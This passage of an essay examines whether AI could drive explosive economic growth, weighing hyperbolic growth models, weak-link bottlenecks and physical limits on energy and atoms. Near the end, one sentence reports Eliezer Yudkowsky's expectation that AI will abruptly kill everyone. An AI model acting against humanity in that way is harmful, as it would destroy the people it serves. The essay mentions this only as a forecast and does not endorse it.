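The simmer scenario would also make our time stand out more. If growth fell to 0.5% in the next century and stayed below that, the 20th and 21st centuries would be among the very few fastest-growing ever, whereas Karnofsky's calculation allows for about 80 such centuries. The scenario challenges only the idea that a period of unusually fast growth must also determine what comes after it.

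### Counting people instead of years

Karnofsky measures history in calendar years, which makes the recent past look very short. Some of his readers replied that discoveries come from people thinking, so we should count people. By their rough estimates, people born since 1650 make up at least a fifth of everyone who has ever lived, and more than half of all the years people have lived came after about 1300. Discoveries should then cluster in recent centuries even if people have not become more inventive.

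In the Asimov chronology that Karnofsky cites, 85% of the pages cover the years after 1500. Those years are about 0.01% of the period in the book but nearly half of all person-years lived, so larger populations explain part of the concentration. Each person-year since 1500 still accounts for more than five times as many pages as each one before it. More literacy and free time might explain some of the remaining difference.

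Counting people also makes it less surprising that we live in a period of rapid discovery when we compare ourselves with the past, but more surprising when we compare ourselves with the future. MacAskill calculates that even with a billion people per century, the Earth could have 10,000 trillion future people. If 82 centuries of fast growth had ten billion people each, they would include fewer than one in ten thousand of that number. Neither count changes the yearly growth rate or the supply of atoms, so step 5 is unaffected.

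Another reader asked whether fast growth is new at all. Past societies may often have grown quickly in peaceful times, only to lose the gains to invasion or plague. In that case, lasting growth is the new thing, and the key question is whether technology has made us better at withstanding disasters. But cancelling a century of 2% annual growth would take a loss of 86%, compared with 39% for a century at 0.5%. Many spells of modest growth could therefore have disappeared this way, while whole centuries at 2% would be harder to miss, at least across a large region.

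The acceleration might also be an illusion. Perhaps only the surplus above subsistence grows, at a constant 2% a year, because people invent things in the time they don't spend securing enough food to survive. When the surplus is 1% of output, the whole economy grows by 0.02% a year. When it is half of output, growth is 1%, and growth approaches 2% as the surplus becomes nearly all of output. Karnofsky's long chart would then curve upward even though the surplus's growth rate never changed. The curve would give no reason to expect an explosion, but the limit on growth would still apply.

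But a constant 2% doesn't fit the past. At that rate, the whole world's surplus a thousand years ago would have been at most $250,000, which wouldn't have paid for one cathedral. The surplus must have grown more slowly for much of the time since, so its growth has sped up too.

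## From limited growth to explosive growth driven by AI

Growth has been a few percent a year for two centuries. The AI that Karnofsky has in mind, which could do all the work that scientific progress requires, might raise it to 100% a year or more. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he argues that the common reaction to such forecasts, that the world doesn't change that fast, sets the burden of proof too high, partly because growth has a limit. If 2% growth has to end at some point, a forecast that it will end isn't extraordinary in itself.

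But the limit gives no reason to expect explosive growth rather than stagnation. An economy would stay within the limit if it stopped growing in 2050, or if it grew 2% a year until the year 9000. If we knew only that steady growth must end within the next 82 centuries, and thought each century equally likely, the chance that it ends in this one would be 1 in 82.

The short record of steady growth is better evidence that the trend could break, and it doesn't depend on counting atoms. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened n times in a row, the chance that it happens the next m times too is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 200 years of steady growth so far and 74 years left until 2100, the chance that it lasts until then is 201/275, or 73%. The other 27% is enough to take a break in the trend seriously, but it includes stagnation and collapse as well as explosive growth.

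Karnofsky cites a report that used a similar method on AI itself. It put the chance of building AI as capable as humans at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, based on little more than how long and how hard people had already tried. His own estimate of two thirds by 2100 therefore needs a good deal of evidence about AI in particular.

Karnofsky also considers the objection that if explosive growth were coming, growth should already be speeding up, and current data show that in the richest countries it isn't. He finds this reasonable, and says it makes him especially skeptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. His main answer is that growth has mostly accelerated when viewed over thousands of years rather than two hundred.

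### Hyperbolic growth

That answer relies on work by his colleague David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Roodman used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They begin at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, and end at $73.6 trillion. He fitted a model in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

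growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive, and under hyperbolic growth the formula has output reaching infinity at a finite date. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman puts B at about 0.55, so the growth rate rises roughly with the square root of output.

Suppose B is one half and growth starts at 2%. After t years, the economy is 1/(1 − t/100)² times its present size, and its growth rate is 2% divided by (1 − t/100).

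| Years from now | Size of the economy (today = 1) | Yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |

For the first fifty years, this hyperbolic growth is hard to tell from ordinary growth. It makes the economy 4 times larger in that time, compared with 2.7 times under constant 2% growth. Nearly all of the explosive growth comes in the last decade.

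Roodman added random shocks to the formula and ran it 10,000 times. Some simulated histories explode thousands of years before our time and some not until after 5000 CE. In runs that start from the world economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never exploding is 1 in 10^69. Those odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that economic growth is unstable and could go up or down. In a version of the model where production uses up natural resources, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

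An earlier forecast gives reason for caution. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

Growth has also fallen below Roodman's curve. He tested his model by fitting it to data from before a given year and comparing its predictions with later growth. Growth in the 19th century was much faster than the model predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower. With his value of B, a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019 and about 9% by 2027. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019.

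### Whether the acceleration was continuous

The older data may not show hyperbolic growth at all. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the estimates behind claims of hyperbolic growth and found that they gave those claims very little support. For example, a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer used population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition explains the rise at least as well as a trend thousands of years old.

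Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and because a model with several separate eras has more parameters to adjust. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any B above zero leads to infinity. He agreed, however, that the acceleration may have come in episodes.

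Karnofsky considers what would follow if Garfinkel's *A note on historical economic growth* is right and history is a series of growth modes, with foraging, farming and industry each growing much faster than the last. In 2000, Hanson extrapolated this pattern to a next mode, probably starting within a century, in which the economy doubles every two weeks or less. Karnofsky therefore thinks his own conclusions would still look "about right", though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. This seems to give the alternative too much credit, since two transitions are very little to extrapolate from. Neither pattern explains why growth should accelerate again after two centuries of nearly constant growth, at least in the leading economies.

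### How AI could restart the acceleration

Karnofsky gives a reason in *The Duplicator* (2021), named after a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies people. He argues that for most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. A machine that turned output into new adults would restore it.

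Roodman uses an example to show why the loop accelerates. An economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. The first generation invests enough to double all four. Twice the inputs with twice the technology give four times the output. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which triples all four and multiplies output by nine. If technology had grown at a fixed rate regardless of investment, the economy's growth rate would have stabilized.

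AI that could do research would work like the duplicator, because people could buy more of it with more output. How much that matters depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth models often describe this as

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ / A^φ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and c, λ and φ are constants. If research effort stays the same, A keeps rising, so growth slows toward zero. For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to grow φ/λ times as fast. One estimate for the United States puts λ/φ at about 0.32, so 1% growth in productivity takes about 3% more research effort every year.

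The economist Charles Jones used this kind of model to explain American growth, in a paper that Karnofsky quotes in *One Cold Link*. Population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% yearly rise in income per person. The rest comes from better education, better use of talent and a growing share of people in research, and none of these gains can continue forever. Jones expects growth in living standards to fall to about 0.3% a year unless something dramatic changes, or to stop if population shrinks.

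The decline could take a long time to arrive because many more people could still become researchers. Fewer than ten million people worldwide do research full time, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. Automation is Jones's other exception. If machines take over enough of the work of finding ideas, his model also reaches infinity.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when growth becomes hyperbolic if AI can replace human workers in general. If doubling the number of machines and AI workers, with no change in technology, multiplies output by 2^β, the condition is that β + λ/φ is greater than 1. With λ/φ at 0.32, β only has to exceed 0.68, so the doubling must raise output by more than about 60%. Growth can therefore explode even if ideas get harder to find quite quickly.

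They also show that explosive growth may not need new technology. From estimates of the brain's computing power and of hardware prices, they calculate that an AI as productive as an American worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow 30% a year by adding more of these AIs. This assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency and also do physical work.

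### Forecasts and weak links

The usual threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. He concluded that both explosion and stagnation were plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at "about even".

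They took two objections most seriously. Governments could restrict AI, though they would probably need lasting global cooperation to prevent explosive growth. A shortage of something that investment can't quickly increase, such as land or energy, could also limit production. They complained that people who raise this objection rarely calculate how much growth the shortage would still allow.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls faster growth "distinctly possible" but expects "weak links" to slow it down. For example, a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

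A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an economy needs many different tasks and can't easily substitute one for another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). If AI makes unlimited amounts of some tasks free, and those tasks used to take up a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half the economy doubles output, automating 90% makes it ten times larger, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times larger. Spread over 40 years, those gains amount to growth of 1.7%, 5.9% and 12.2% a year. For output to grow 30% a year for 40 years in this way, AI would have to take over all but 1/36,000 of the economy. This is why Jones argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

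The assumptions about automation matter just as much. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner and expects at least 30% by then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), yearly growth rises by roughly 30 percentage points under the default settings. But the model leaves out regulation and social friction, which *On Not Feeling the AGI* considers some of the most important things to model.

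None of these disagreements has anything to do with the supply of atoms in the galaxy.

### The same limits, with near-zero growth

The philosopher Magnus Vinding reached a different conclusion from much the same physics four years before Karnofsky's essay. In *The future of growth* (2017), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he used Hanson's calculation and similar limits on computing and energy. For example, if computers kept doubling in power every two years, they would reach the limits of physics in about 250 years. Vinding concluded that growth must fall to nearly zero soon on a cosmic timescale, and that the growth rate might already have peaked. Until the 1960s, growth had sped up every few doublings of the world economy. The economy has doubled three times since 1965, but growth has fallen from about 6% to 3.5% a year on the figures he used.

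He doesn't rule out a later explosion, but in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) he argues that it isn't the most likely outcome. His reasons are that most economists don't expect one, scientific progress has slowed, and many technologies have little room to improve. Electric motors, for instance, are already about 90% efficient.

The point about motors is weaker than it looks, since an economy with more workers can build more motors. Vinding also argued that rapid growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models had stopped in 2018, but developers have since trained far larger ones. His point about the long slowdown is better, and it fits Jones's account. If AI can't replace researchers, we should expect near-zero growth, and the economy would never come near the limit on atoms.

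### How the limits shorten an explosion

If growth explodes, the economy would reach its limits much sooner. Growth that would take 8,200 years at 2% a year would take about 620 years at 30% and 234 years at 100%. If the economy doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's projection, the same growth would take nine years.

Even these figures are too long, because settlers would not have time to reach most of the galaxy. If they expanded at the speed of light, the matter within their reach could keep up with 100% annual growth for only the first 4.3 years, about the time light takes to reach the nearest star. Explosive growth would therefore have to rely mostly on the solar system, which has about 10^57 atoms. After 189 years of growth at 100% a year, the economy would equal about one present world economy per atom. Even if each atom could support that much, explosive growth would probably end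 in stagnation within a few centuries.

Energy gives shorter times still. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when demand would equal the Sun's whole output:

t = ln(L/D) / r

L is the Sun's output, D is the world's present energy use and r is the growth rate. The logarithm is 30.6, so the answer is 1,020 years at 3% growth and 204 years at 15%. (Their table rounds the logarithm to 30 and gives 1,000 and 200.)

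The 15% is the recent annual growth rate of data centers' electricity use, measured over five years. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all human energy use, although by their own figures AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. The starting point makes little difference, however. If AI used 1.5% of all energy, which is an overestimate, and only that part grew, it would reach the Sun's output only 28 years later than if all energy use grew at 15%.

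The main problem with this estimate is the assumption that 15% growth could continue for two centuries. A small industry can grow that fast while the rest of the energy system hardly changes. Once it used most of the world's power, the whole system would have to grow 15% a year, and on Earth the waste heat would raise the surface to the boiling point of water after about 67 years. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves expect that higher electricity prices and more efficient computing could slow the growth well before then. The 204-year figure illustrates how quickly 15% growth compounds, but it is not a plausible forecast.

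### What current growth figures can show

US growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes, so AI has not visibly changed the trend. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) predicts that the effect on growth will stay modest for a decade or two, even if AI keeps improving very quickly.

The steady trend counts against any forecast in which growth should already be very fast, but hardly counts against slower versions of hyperbolic growth. In the example that takes 100 years, growth rises only from 2% to 2.2% in the first decade, and a single recession would hide that. A sudden explosion would not have to show up early either. In his comments on Garfinkel, Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up 10% of output, it would add about five percentage points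 to yearly growth. A sector that began at 0.3% of output and doubled every year would take about five years to reach 10%.

Growth figures might give no warning of a collapse either. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

Evidence from AI research itself would be more direct. If a lab's progress kept accelerating as it used more AI researchers, and its extra computing power couldn't explain all of the acceleration, that would show that AI can speed up research. Faster research might still not raise output across the economy, because weak links could hold output back.
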